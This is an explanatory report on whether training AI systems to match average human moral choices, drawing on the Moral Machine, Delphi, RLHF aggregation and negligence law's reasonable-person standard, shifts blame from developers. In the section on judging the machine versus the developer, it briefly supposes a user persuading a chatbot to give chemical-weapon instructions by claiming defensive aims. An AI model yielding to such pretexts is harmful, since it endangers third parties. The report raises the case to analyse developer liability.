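# Does matching average human moral choices shift blame away from AI developers?

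## What does it mean to fit an AI to average human moral choices?

Developers, the organisations that design and train AI systems, sometimes have to settle moral questions in advance, and one way to do so is to copy the public's answers. Suppose a company that makes self-driving cars must decide what a car should do if its brakes fail and it will hurt somebody whichever way it steers. The company surveys several thousand people, trains the car's software on their answers and sells the car. A year later, one car's brakes fail. The car stays on course and breaks a pedestrian's legs; swerving would have driven its passenger into a wall. The pedestrian asks why the company built a car that would do this to her, and the company replies that most people made the same choice when asked the same question.

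This report calls that reply the typical-conduct defence: the developer is not to blame, because its system did what most people would do. The strength of this defence depends on law, on moral philosophy, and on what the company did between running the survey and selling the car. That work involves more decisions than the phrase "trained on the answers" suggests.

### The steps of fitting

Statisticians speak of fitting a model to data when they adjust it until its output matches the data. Fitting an AI system to human moral choices means the same thing, with data about what people do or approve. The work has six steps:

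1. Choose the population whose answers will count.
2. Choose the questions, including which features of a situation the respondents get to see.
3. Collect the answers.
4. Combine them, because people disagree and a car can do only one thing at a time.
5. Train the system until its choices match the combined answers.
6. Decide where to override the result, for instance where it would break the law.

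Real projects do not always separate these decisions (training a chatbot on human ratings combines the ratings and trains the model in a single calculation), but somebody has to make each one, if only by accepting a default. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that when a developer hands its moral questions to the public, the moral problem moves into these decisions, because who has a say, how to measure their views and which rule combines them are all moral choices.

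The "average" of people's moral choices can be the mean answer, the majority answer, or the full distribution of answers. The answers may concern what people do or what they say ought to happen. The best-known projects use answers about what ought to happen.

### Whose answers, and to which questions

In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere launched a website called the Moral Machine. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. Each decision concerned a self-driving car that could not avoid a fatal accident. The visitor saw two pictures, one showing what would happen if the car stayed on course and the other if it swerved. In each, the car killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. Visitors clicked on the outcome they thought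 the car should bring about.

Each session had 13 of these dilemmas. Twelve tested six traits, with two dilemmas for each: the characters' sex, age, fitness, social status, species (people or pets) and number. The other dilemma was random. The software also varied whether sparing a group required a swerve, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, for a total of nine factors.

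Awad and colleagues estimated how much each of the nine factors changed a group's chance of survival, averaged over the other features of the scenario. The three strongest preferences were for people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters' chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than old characters', so roughly three in four choices spared the young. Weaker preferences favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over the homeless.

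These figures are means over everyone who happened to visit, a sample that was not drawn to represent any country, let alone the world. Awad and colleagues describe it as arguably close to the tech-minded internet users who might buy such a car first. When they grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by their preferences, they found three clusters: a Western one (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one (including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and a Southern one (Latin America, plus France and some places with French ties). The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where respondents also had a weaker preference for people over pets.

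A public website puts each of 117 countries on a scale from 0, the weakest preference found in any of them, to 1, the strongest. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), which adapts those scores to test robots, lists 0.68 for the United States on sparing the greater number, 0.53 for Mexico, 0.21 for China and 0.00 for Japan. (A zero means that Japan came last of the 117. It does not mean that Japanese respondents were indifferent to numbers.)

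In simple cases, the choice of which population to survey would probably change a car's behavior little. Awad and colleagues checked six characteristics of their respondents, such as age, income and religion, and none of them divided people into groups with opposite preferences. The groups held the same preferences more or less strongly, and the country clusters also differed largely in the strength of their preferences. A car that must hit either one child or one pensioner would therefore do the same thing under most choices of population. But if the choice is between one child and three pensioners, the answer depends on how a population weighs youth against numbers, so two companies that surveyed different countries could build cars that kill different people in the same situation.

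The questions matter as much as the people who answer them. Each Moral Machine scenario offered two certain outcomes, with every character correctly identified. Visitors' clicks recorded which outcome they said they preferred, but not how strongly they preferred it or how they behaved when driving.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) describes a research system, Delphi, that draws on 1.7 million judgments about everyday morality. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, judged short descriptions such as "helping a friend" or "helping a friend spread fake news". Most of these crowdworkers were educated white Americans. Jiang and colleagues present the judgments as a record of what the participants thought, without necessarily endorsing those views. Delphi's output reflects the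 choice of population. For example, it labels eating with the left hand in India as normal, although people there regard it as unclean.

### Combining answers that disagree

Suppose the car company puts its dilemma to 100 people. Fifty-five choose A (stay on course and hit the pedestrian), and 45 choose B (swerve and injure the passenger). Now suppose the same brake failure happens to 1,000 cars.

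| How the company combines the answers | Pedestrians hurt (A) | Passengers hurt (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 1,000 | 0 |
| Matching the distribution of answers | about 550 | about 450 |
| Weighting by strength of feeling, if B's supporters feel three times as strongly | 0 | 1,000 |

A majority rule picks A every time, because 55 of the hundred respondents chose A and 45 chose B. A system that matches the distribution picks A 55% of the time, as if it followed the answer of a randomly chosen respondent before each crash. Weighting by strength of feeling may overturn the majority. If those who chose A hardly minded either way and count for 1 each, while those who chose B count for 3 each, A scores 55 and B scores 135. B wins whenever its supporters feel more than 55/45, or about 1.2, times as strongly. The respondents' choices are the same under all three methods, so who gets hurt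 depends on which method the company chooses.

It also changes what the company can truthfully say after a crash. With a majority rule, the company can always say that most people chose this outcome. With a system that matches the distribution, it can say that after about 550 of the crashes. After the other 450, it can say only that a large minority chose the outcome.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system that used Moral Machine data to let people vote, in effect, on dilemmas they had never been shown. The system estimated a separate model of each of 1,303,778 visitors from their 18,254,285 comparisons, then averaged the models rather than the votes. Each model is a list of 23 weights, β, one for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of elderly women among the victims or whether the pedestrians were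 crossing illegally. An outcome x has the score β·x, which is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The chance that the visitor prefers x to another outcome z is Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give a 50% chance, which approaches 100% as the score of x rises above that of z.

Noothigattu and colleagues then averaged all 1.3 million lists. In an emergency, the car would use the mean weights to score the available outcomes and pick the one with the highest score. They proved that applying any of the common voting rules to this summary model would give the same winner. To test how much the averaging loses, they compared the mean weights with a simulated vote of the individual models. The two methods picked the same outcome 98.2% of the time when there were two outcomes to choose from, and 95.1% when there were ten. These figures don't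 measure how well each model captures its visitor, and Noothigattu and colleagues concede that, with about 14 answers per visitor, the models may not be very accurate.

According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Edmond Awad described the Moral Machine website's original purpose as purely descriptive, and the voting system later turned its record of opinions into a test of whether a machine acts morally.

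Averaging weights can give a minority less influence than its share of the population. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) imagined a population of two groups, each with uniform views, and calculated how often the smaller group prevails when the two disagree. A 45% minority wins fewer than 45% of the disputes, and it wins fewer still as the groups' views move further apart. By their formula, it wins about 44% if the groups agree on half of all dilemmas, about 21% if they agree on one in eighteen, and none if their weights are exact opposites.

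In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) formally prove that worst case and propose a different mean, which averages the directions of the lists of weights. Under certain assumptions about the dilemmas, this mean guarantees every group agreement at least in proportion to its size over the long run. But they also tested five ways of combining preferences on three real datasets, including the Moral Machine's, and the respondents were so alike that every method easily met this standard. The methods differed only when the researchers selected respondents who disagreed more. So for a company with Moral Machine data, the choice of mean may matter little over thousands of dilemmas, though it could still decide close cases.

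Chatbot developers also combine people's answers, often without intending to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training on human ratings, raters compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to give each reply a score that predicts the raters' choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. The data don't include which rater made each choice, so the second model has to give each reply a single score for all raters.

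Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this procedure amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. With two replies this is majority rule, but with three the result can differ. Suppose 55 of 100 raters rank the replies A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. A wins 55% of its comparisons against both B and C, so it averages 55%. B wins 45% against A and 100% against C, so it averages 72.5%. Given enough comparisons, spread evenly over the three replies, the chatbot learns to prefer B, although most raters prefer A.

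Raters' marks also don't show how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and give low marks to information about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students, who relied on that information to see how they could pay for college, lose a great deal. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every method of training on preferences contains a collective decision rule, whether or not the developer thinks of it as one.

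Much current research asks how language models can preserve disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) review work up to October 2026 in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* and note that developers often still combine everyone's judgments into a single preferred response. One alternative is to match the share of each answer in a stated population. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) sets a similar target, in which each group's favourite answer appears roughly in proportion to the group's size. Wu and Bodhwani show that even a perfect match can mislead. If one of two equal-sized groups prefers an option 80% of the time and the other 20%, a system that swaps the two rates still reproduces the overall 50% exactly.

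By default, chatbots seem to settle on one answer to a moral question. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of ten language models, now old, with those of Reddit users on 1,618 real dilemmas. Where the users largely agreed, the models matched them well. Where the users split almost evenly, the share of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable differed from the users' share by 30 percentage points or more, and even the best models frequently gave one dominant verdict. On a 55/45 question, such a model behaves more like a majority rule than a system that matches the distribution, though its verdict may not be the majority's.

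### Training, and where to override

Training extends the combined answers to situations that nobody judged. Jiang and colleagues trained an existing language model on their 1.7 million judgments so that it could judge situations described in ordinary words. On examples kept out of training, the resulting model, Delphi, matched the crowdworkers' verdicts 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2023, reached 79.5%. Delphi also responds to context. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The 92.8% figure measures agreement with those particular crowdworkers, not whether they were right.

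Developers copy people's moral choices only up to a point. In the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues, the car would use the vote only if every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not dictate an answer. Jiang and colleagues corrected their model, Delphi, after training it on people's moral judgments. They tested whether it would affirm basic human rights for 213 kinds of people, and it failed in 1.3% of cases, most often for the poor and for people from regions in conflict. Extra training examples, chosen with social justice in mind, reduced this to 0.7%. In another version, they combined Delphi's verdicts with ten general moral principles. A developer can also influence the model earlier, through its instructions to raters. In one dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, part of the raters' task was to prefer replies that did not go along with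 harmful requests.

Some overrides come from outside the company. In 2017, a German ethics commission proposed prohibiting self-driving cars from distinguishing between people by age. A company that complied would have to discard the preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest in the Moral Machine data. Its cars would then follow the majority's choices on some questions and the commission's on others.

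### Blame, liability and the defence

When the injured pedestrian asks whether the company is to blame, she may mean moral blame: did the company do wrong, and may others criticise it for that? She may mean public blame, which is whom people actually blame. Researchers can measure this in experiments, but people may blame the wrong party. Her lawyer will ask about legal liability, a duty to compensate her for the harm. A company can be liable without being to blame, since some laws make a manufacturer pay for a defective product however careful it was. She may also want an explanation of what the car did and who decided that it should. Any of these can apply without the others. For example, the company might pay in full while denying all wrongdoing, or it might not have to pay but still owe her an explanation of why the car would hit her to spare its passenger.

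The developer may not be the only party open to blame. A taxi firm might have put the car into service (lawyers and regulators call such a firm the deployer), and the passenger was using it. The typical-conduct defence concerns only the developer.

Anyone who wants to escape blame can offer a justification or an excuse. A justification is a claim that the act was right, and an excuse is a claim that the act was wrong but the person should not be blamed for it. A driver who wrecks a garden fence to avoid a child has done the right thing, so he has a justification. A driver with half a second to react may panic and steer into a cyclist, and many people would hesitate to condemn him, though nobody thinks he did the right thing. "Anyone would have done the same" can be a justification, meaning that so many people approve of the choice that it must be right, or an excuse, meaning that it would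 be unfair to expect better of the person who made it.

Written out, the company's defence runs as follows:

1. People do not blame an ordinary person who makes this choice in this situation.
2. The system makes the same choice in the same situation.
3. The same act deserves the same judgment, whoever or whatever performs it.
4. So the developer is not to blame.

The first premise is about how people judge other people, and it could hold because they think the choice is justified or because they excuse it. The Moral Machine does not test this premise directly, since visitors said what a car should do, not whom they would blame. The second premise, that the system makes the same choice, is technical. Fitting is supposed to make it true, but whether it is true of a given crash depends on the population, the questions, the rule for combining answers and the overrides. The third premise is a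 principle of consistency, which is appealing because it seems arbitrary to condemn a car for steering exactly as a blameless driver would. The conclusion then moves from the system to the developer, assuming that the company answers for the car's choice and for nothing worse.

A company might add that it would look presumptuous for its engineers to follow their own moral views, since critics could ask who had appointed them. Awad and colleagues hold that neither engineers nor ethicists should settle these principles alone. Jiang and colleagues say one advantage of learning from many people's judgments is that researchers put in fewer of their own.

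In court, the company would make much the same argument in different words. Negligence law compares a defendant's conduct with that of a "reasonable person", so the company's lawyers would claim that a reasonable person would have made the same choice, and they would offer the survey as evidence.

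## Is the law's reasonable person the average person?

The survey helps the company's lawyers only if a court may determine what a reasonable person would do from what most people do or approve. Judges have described the reasonable person for almost two centuries, and their leading decisions mostly weigh against the company's argument. Experiments with ordinary people, who apply the standard as jurors in the United States, support that argument more.

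### From the hayrick to the Clapham omnibus

In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English farmer stacked hay close to his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that the stack might catch fire, but he said he would chance it. The hay ignited and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had followed his own best judgment and should not have to pay for lacking greater intelligence. The judges answered that a standard tied to each defendant's judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", and asked instead what a man of ordinary prudence would have done.

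The decision made the standard independent of the defendant's own judgment, for good reason. A reviewer on the legal website Jotwell imagines a driver who cares far too much about getting to the beach early. If the law measured his care by his own priorities, his selfishness would entitle him to endanger other people more than a less selfish driver may. But "ordinary prudence" leaves open whether the farmer had to be as careful as farmers usually are or as careful as they should be.

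In *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), a water company's pipe failed in an exceptionally hard frost and flooded a house. The court defined negligence, in words lawyers still quote, as failing to do what a reasonable man would do when guided by the considerations that "ordinarily regulate the conduct of human affairs", or doing what a "prudent and reasonable man" would not. This definition leaves it unclear whether the reasonable man is the average man, because "ordinarily" suggests common practice but "prudent" is a term of praise. The company won because it had prepared for the frosts of ordinary years, and a reasonable man would have done no more.

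People who equate the reasonable person with the average person usually cite Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice. In *The Common Law* (1881), he wrote that life in society requires "a certain average of conduct", and that the law determines liability by what would be blameworthy in the average man. An economic analysis called *Reasonableness* cites him when it describes the reasonable person as the average person, with the traits commonly found in the community. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, thinks this misreads Holmes. Holmes also wrote of how "prudent men are in the habit of acting" and of an "ideal average prudent man", so Tobia takes him to mean the usual conduct of prudent people. If Tobia is right, a survey of all visitors to a website samples the wrong population, because it isn't limited to prudent people.

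English judges have described the reasonable man as "the man on the Clapham omnibus", an ordinary passenger on a London bus. In *Healthcare at Home v Common Services Agency* (2014), a UK Supreme Court case about whether a Scottish health body had worded an invitation to tender clearly enough, Lord Reed called this figure a legal fiction. He said that testimony from real bus passengers about what they would have done would be irrelevant, even if a party could prove that they were reasonable people. Judges may hear evidence about the circumstances of a case, but they apply the standard themselves.

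Justice Stephen Breyer made a similar point in a 2004 US Supreme Court dissent, in a case about the police questioning of a seventeen-year-old. He wrote that the reasonable person standard did not require a court to pretend that the boy was the statistically average American, "a working, married, 35-year-old white female with a high school degree".

A survey of several thousand people is the same kind of evidence as testimony from Lord Reed's bus passengers, but from more people. In England, where a judge without a jury decides nearly every negligence claim, the company could therefore expect its survey to count for very little as proof of what a reasonable person would do.

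### What people do, what they ought to do, or both

Scholars disagree about why the average should not determine what is reasonable, and some think it should at least count. Tobia sorts their theories into three groups.

Statistical theories, which hold that reasonable conduct is common conduct, have few defenders today. The legal philosopher Peter Westen, whom Tobia quotes, objects that average people sometimes behave worse than their community is entitled to expect, and then have to answer for it. A driver who hits someone while texting is careless even if most drivers on that road look at their phones. In *The Nature of Reasonableness*, Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) call the simplest version, that reasonable conduct just is average conduct, "plainly false".

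Under prescriptive theories, reasonable conduct is what people ought to do, but supporters of these theories disagree about what that is. Gardner (2001) argues in *The Mysterious Case of the Reasonable Person* that the reasonable person is simply someone whose conduct is justified. On this view, the law deliberately leaves open what makes conduct justified, so that a court can consider whatever reasons bear on the case.

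Economists offer something more exact. In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand proposed what lawyers now call the Hand formula. A person who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the increase in the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss if the harm happens. Suppose the car company could have fitted a backup brake for $60 a car. Over the car's life, the backup would have lowered the chance of a serious injury by 1 in 20,000, and such an injury costs $2 million. P × L is then $100, so the company should have fitted the brake. At $150 a car, it could reasonably have left it out. No term in the formula stands for what most people would do, and a precaution that nobody takes can still be one that the formula requires.

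The economists' main rivals draw on Immanuel Kant's idea that nobody may treat another person merely as a means. For them, conduct is unreasonable when it imposes a significant risk on people who have not accepted it. On the strictest Kantian view, B is irrelevant. If the risk to the pedestrian was significant, the price of the backup brake does not justify imposing it on her. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, does not settle this dispute. Tobia and colleagues point out that it lists all three of Hand's quantities as primary factors but does not adopt the formula.

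Hybrid theories, which Tobia defends, hold that reasonableness depends on both what people do and what they should do. In his example from criminal law, some American states excuse a crime committed under threat if "a person of reasonable firmness" would have given in too. To apply that rule, a jury needs some idea of how much pressure most people can stand, since it would be unfair to demand heroism. It also needs a view of how much they ought to stand, because widespread cowardice should not excuse every such crime.

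Under a statistical theory, the car company's survey would be close to decisive if it measured the right thing. Under a hybrid theory, the jury should give it some weight, but other considerations could outweigh it. Under a prescriptive theory, it is at best a clue. If thousands of people with no stake in the matter approve of a choice, they may have noticed a good reason for it.

### Miller and Perry's proof

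Westen objects that the average can be bad. Miller and Perry (2012), in *The Reasonable Person*, go much further and argue that definitions based on observed practice or opinion are "logically unacceptable", which leaves only definitions that rest on a moral commitment. Their method comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of turning many people's views into one collective decision. Miller (2013), in *Community Standards*, sets out the model for determining which works a community considers obscene, and notes that he and Perry applied it to negligence.

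Carried over to negligence, the model begins with a list of every way in which a person might act. Each member of the community sorts the acts into careless and acceptable ones. People may sort them however they like, except that nobody may call every act careless. A rule then combines all these opinions into a community standard, which must also leave at least one act acceptable, since otherwise a defendant would be negligent whatever he did. Miller puts four conditions on the rule:

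1. If everyone sorts the acts in the same way, the community standard is the same too.
2. If everyone becomes more tolerant, the standard does not become stricter.
3. Everyone's opinion counts equally.
4. The rule does not favour any act in advance of people's opinions about it.

Majority rule can make a person negligent whatever he does, although it seems to fit the reasonable person standard. Suppose a driver's car breaks down at night on a bend, and three people are asked what he may do. Ann accepts only staying in the car with the lights flashing, Ben accepts only walking back to warn the traffic, and Cal accepts only pushing the car onto the verge. Whichever of these the driver chooses, two of the three people condemn it.

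A stricter voting threshold does not help for long. If a hundred people each accept a different act, 99 of them condemn any given one. Miller's conditions dictate what the standard must be in a community like this:

- The standard cannot accept anything outside those hundred acts. If everyone accepted all hundred and nothing else, then by condition 1 the standard would accept exactly those. The real community is less tolerant than that, so by condition 2 its standard cannot be more tolerant.
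- The standard has to accept something, so it accepts at least one of the hundred.
- Each of the hundred acts has exactly one supporter. Since conditions 3 and 4 rule out favouring any person or any act, the standard must accept all of them.
- Now let these people become more tolerant, as real people presumably are. By condition 2, all hundred acts remain acceptable.

One supporter is therefore enough to make an act acceptable, and an act is careless only if every member of the community condemns it. The theorem covers any community in which each person accepts at least as many acts as there are people in it, because we can then always pick a different act for each person. Miller considers this a mild requirement when the list contains everything anyone could do.

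No court could work with a standard that made conduct unreasonable only when everyone agreed it was, since one reckless citizen could make drunk driving reasonable. In *A Group's a Group, No Matter How Small* (2013), which applies the same reasoning to defamation, Miller and Perry call this unanimity rule implausible except in small groups. An earlier paper by Miller, *The "Reasonable Man" and other legal standards*, reads the rule more practically, as requiring a jury to agree unanimously before it finds a defendant negligent, which is possible among twelve people but not across a country.

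The unanimity rule would clear the car company if even one respondent found its choice acceptable, so its 55% majority would be more than enough. A standard that clears almost everyone is useless, and Miller and Perry conclude that courts should not try to define the reasonable person by people's opinions at all.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends on communities like the one at the bend, where people have no acceptable act in common. On many questions about care, everyone accepts at least one act. For example, people may disagree about how fast one may drive past a school but all think that slower is safer. Each person then has a limit, and the middle one becomes the limit under majority rule. The majority never condemns every speed, because everyone accepts the slowest. Miller argues that his rule must work for any pattern of opinion because nobody has found an objective way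 to compare works for obscenity, but speeds, distances and braking times are much easier to compare.

The brake failure itself falls outside the proof for another reason. With only two options, and nobody allowed to condemn both, a majority cannot condemn both either. So the company could say without contradiction that the community's standard on "stay or swerve" is whatever the majority accepts. But the pedestrian's lawyer can add options, such as slowing down earlier, sounding the horn or having a backup brake. With more options, the patterns that defeat majority rule become possible again.

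Miller's model also combines opinions about which acts are acceptable. It does not show a logical problem with measuring what people do, and anyone with enough sensors can calculate the average distance that drivers keep from the car in front. In *Good Faith Performance* (2013), an article on contract law, Miller and Perry separate common practice from common moral views and argue that every definition based on either is "theoretically unsound or impractical". For driving, though, Westen's simpler objection that the average distance may be too short seems better.

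The proof doesn't rule out every standard based on opinion, but it shows that a court relying on public opinion would need to say which options people were choosing between and why their answers could be combined. A company that relies on a survey should have to do the same.

### How lay people judge

American judges usually leave the question of reasonable care to the jury and say little about what "reasonable" means. As Baumgartner and Kneer (2023) observe in *The meaning of 'reasonable'*, jurors are then bound to use the word's ordinary meaning, so their understanding of it partly determines the law in practice.

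Tobia ran three experiments on that understanding. He collected people's estimates of the average, the ideal and the reasonable amount of various things that come up in legal disputes, such as lawyers' fees, loan interest and the number of loud events per year on a football field near houses. The reasonable amount tended to fall between the other two. Two of his results show the pattern in both directions:

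| Mean estimate | Average | Reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks of delay before a criminal trial | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Weeks in which a customer can return a product | 4 | 5 | 6 |

People's judgments of what is reasonable fell 70% of the way from the average to the ideal for the trial, and halfway for the refund. Across the experiments, the average and the ideal together predicted these judgments better than either did alone. If jurors think about crashes as they think about refunds, common conduct will pull their standard below the ideal, but matching common conduct will not be enough to satisfy them. The averages in these experiments are what participants believed to be average. A company with a good survey could correct a jury's mistaken belief about what most people do, which could help or hurt the company.

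Trial delays and refund periods are numerical quantities, and they don't involve injuries. Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, came closer to the car company's situation by asking people to judge behaviour in negligence cases. Two of his four experiments compared the influence of information about what other people do with that of information about whether a precaution was worth its cost. Participants' judgments consistently depended on how others behave. Their judgments did not depend in any of the four experiments on whether the precaution was cost-justified, which is the only thing that matters under the Hand formula.

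The other two experiments examined whether people who judge a defendant by "what others do" compare the defendant with the average person or expect something better than average. Jaeger found support for both, and suggests that the standard people apply may depend on the context. This matters to a developer because a system fitted to the average would meet the first standard but might fail the second.

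Jaeger's later work complicates the result about costs. In *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), he gave 1,046 participants simple negligence cases that stated in plain language the cost of the precaution, the probability of harm and the size of the loss. The five experiments covered property damage, an injury claim against an individual and an injury claim against a company. This time participants judged defendants more harshly when the precaution cost less than the expected harm, so people can weigh costs against benefits when they are given the figures.

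But they gave extra weight to risk. They judged conduct more unreasonable as P × L rose, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost, and P had the strongest influence. The effect persisted when Jaeger told participants what a cost-benefit analysis recommended. It also didn't matter whether the risk fell on one identified person or was spread over many unidentified ones. In the backup brake example, a company that left out the brake because it cost $150 and saved $100 would not be negligent under the formula, but jurors might still count the probability of injury against it.

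These five experiments were about the inputs to the Hand formula, so they don't contradict the earlier finding that people care what others do. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that a developer would be unwise to rely on cost-benefit reasoning alone. In experiments that Jaeger reviews, the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that lay people often wanted to impose punitive damages on a company because it had carried out an explicit cost-benefit analysis. A jury may respond better to "most people would have done the same" than to "we calculated that it wasn't worth it", although textbooks treat the calculation as the more respectable argument.

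Evidence from language suggests the opposite. Baumgartner and Kneer studied the adjectives that writers join to the word "reasonable". Writers tend to pair praise with praise, as in "honest and kind", while a neutral word such as "yellow" goes with almost anything. The researchers trained a classifier on how much the tone of the neighbouring adjectives varies, and it labelled "reasonable" as evaluative in most cases. They conclude that ordinary people use the word mainly to say that something is good or right. This supports prescriptive theories and counts against statistical and hybrid ones, though the researchers add that their conclusion about hybrid theories depends on how they chose to test for them.

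The language study and Jaeger's experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the study is evidence about what "reasonable" means and the experiments are evidence about what sways people when they apply the word. "Delicious" is a word of praise, yet a tourist may judge which restaurant is delicious by the length of the queue. Similarly, a juror who calls a driver reasonable may be approving of him after considering what other drivers do. A developer in court has more reason to care about the experiments, because jurors have to apply the word.

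The classifier labelled "careful", "ordinary" and "prudent" as descriptive, although judges use these words almost interchangeably with "reasonable" when they instruct juries. If the labels are right, a jury that hears about the care of an "ordinary" person may be more willing to accept evidence of what ordinary people do than one that hears only about "reasonable" care, which could affect the company's chances. This is a guess based on word use rather than on verdicts.

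Most of the experiments used Americans. Tobia and colleagues studied judgments of reasonableness among 2,351 people in ten countries (Brazil, Colombia, Germany, India, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United States). They found a common core in how people judged what is reasonable, across languages, legal systems and levels of legal training. If lay and expert judgments share this core, evidence of typical conduct might also influence the professional judges who decide these cases in much of Europe. But people in different countries can share a concept of reasonableness and still differ over how to weigh one child against three pensioners.

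### Language models as stand-in jurors

AI systems may become a way to find out what lay people think is reasonable. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) reran three published studies of lay judgment, on negligence, consent and contracts, with language models in place of people. Because the models had no memory of earlier sessions, Arbel could treat thousands of sessions as separate participants and randomly assign them to different versions of a case. It also meant that a model could not adjust its answers to fit earlier ones.

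In about 10,000 simulated decisions, the models reproduced the main patterns in the human data. In the negligence cases, they gave more weight to whether the defendant had behaved as others do than to costs and benefits. Their training data certainly included the Hand formula, so this suggests that they had learned how lay people judge as well as what is in law books. They were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters, exaggerating some effects and understating others.

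Arbel proposes that judges consult such simulations to check their own intuitions, roughly as they consult a dictionary. The car company could also use one before a trial, as a cheap mock jury. Simulated jurors would be weaker evidence of public approval than the survey the company already has. Lord Reed thought the testimony of real passengers irrelevant, and he would hardly have treated simulated testimony differently. It would also be somewhat circular to defend one AI system's choice with another system's estimate of what people think of it.

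### What the survey is worth in court

An American jury might well find the company's survey persuasive, although no doctrine makes typical conduct decisive. Courts similarly treat an industry's customs as evidence of reasonable care, not as the measure of it. How persuasive the survey is would depend on what the company measured. One weakness of a survey like the Moral Machine is that it records only opinions, whereas Jaeger's participants responded to information about how other people behave. Recordings of how thousands of drivers brake and steer in emergencies would be much closer to what influenced those participants, although most drivers probably don't choose anything in an emergency.

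The size of the majority matters too. A choice that 95% of people approve of is hard to call unreasonable. With a 55/45 split, a randomly chosen jury of twelve would include, on average, about five people who would have made the other choice. Some of them might still find the company's choice acceptable, since people can prefer one option without condemning the other. But Arbel cites experiments by Simpson, Alicke and colleagues (2020), who found that people judging someone else's harmful act rely more on what they would have done than on the standard of a reasonably prudent person.

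A narrow majority may also hurt the company before trial. Under the *Restatement*, the jury decides whether conduct lacked reasonable care whenever reasonable minds can differ. A company would often prefer that a judge dismiss the claim before a jury hears about the pedestrian's injuries. If the company's own survey shows the public almost evenly divided, the pedestrian's lawyer can cite it to argue that reasonable minds differ and the case must go to trial.

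The jurors will know how things turned out. Kneer found in 2022, in work that Baumgartner and Kneer summarise, that people's judgments of whether a decision was reasonable depend strongly on whether it ended well or badly. The survey respondents were judging a hypothetical accident in which somebody was bound to suffer, while the jurors will be looking at a woman who actually suffered. The company therefore cannot assume that the jurors would agree with the respondents.

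Her lawyer can also reply that the respondents said what should happen in the last second before a crash, while the company had years to think about that second and how to prevent it. No survey result can rebut this, however large the majority.

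## Does the law judge the machine's choice or the developer's?

The pedestrian's lawyer can ask whether the car did what a careful driver would have done in the last second before the crash, and also whether the company took enough care in designing, testing and releasing the car. A company that relies on the typical-conduct defence treats an answer to the first question as an answer to the second.

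Judging the machine's choice and judging the developer's can give different results. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a user who gets instructions for a chemical weapon from a chatbot by convincing it that she wants to defend people against one. The chatbot may have been as careful as a reasonable person would be before helping her. Its developer could still be negligent if the company had no monitoring that would have detected her intentions. The reverse can also happen. A company might test its self-driving cars thoroughly, and one could still swerve into a cyclist because of a fault that no sensible test would have found. A human driver who did this would look careless, but the company may have taken all reasonable care.

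A car and a driver can make the same movement as a result of different decisions. The driver has a second to decide, alone, about one crash. The company has years to consult engineers and lawyers and simulate the crash thousands of times, and it decides for every car it sells. A judge could therefore excuse the driver and blame the company without being inconsistent. Even if the third premise of the defence is true, and the same act deserves the same judgment, it may not help the company, because the company's act was to choose a rule for steering and sell cars that follow it.

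### Sudden emergency

Drivers who choose badly in a crisis can often rely on the sudden-emergency doctrine. In *Cordas v Peerless Transportation* (1941), an armed robber got into a New York taxi and ordered the driver to go. The driver braked hard and jumped out, but the taxi rolled onto the pavement and hit a mother and her two children. The court dismissed the family's claim, reasoning that a person in an emergency need not show the judgment required of someone with time to deliberate.

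The emergency must be unexpected and leave little time to think, and the defendant must not have caused it through carelessness. The defendant must also have responded as a reasonable person might have under the same pressure. Formally, the standard of care stays the same. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* treats an emergency as one of the circumstances a jury considers when deciding what a reasonably careful person would have done. In 2013, Colorado's Supreme Court told trial judges to stop giving juries a separate instruction on emergencies, partly because it could mislead jurors.

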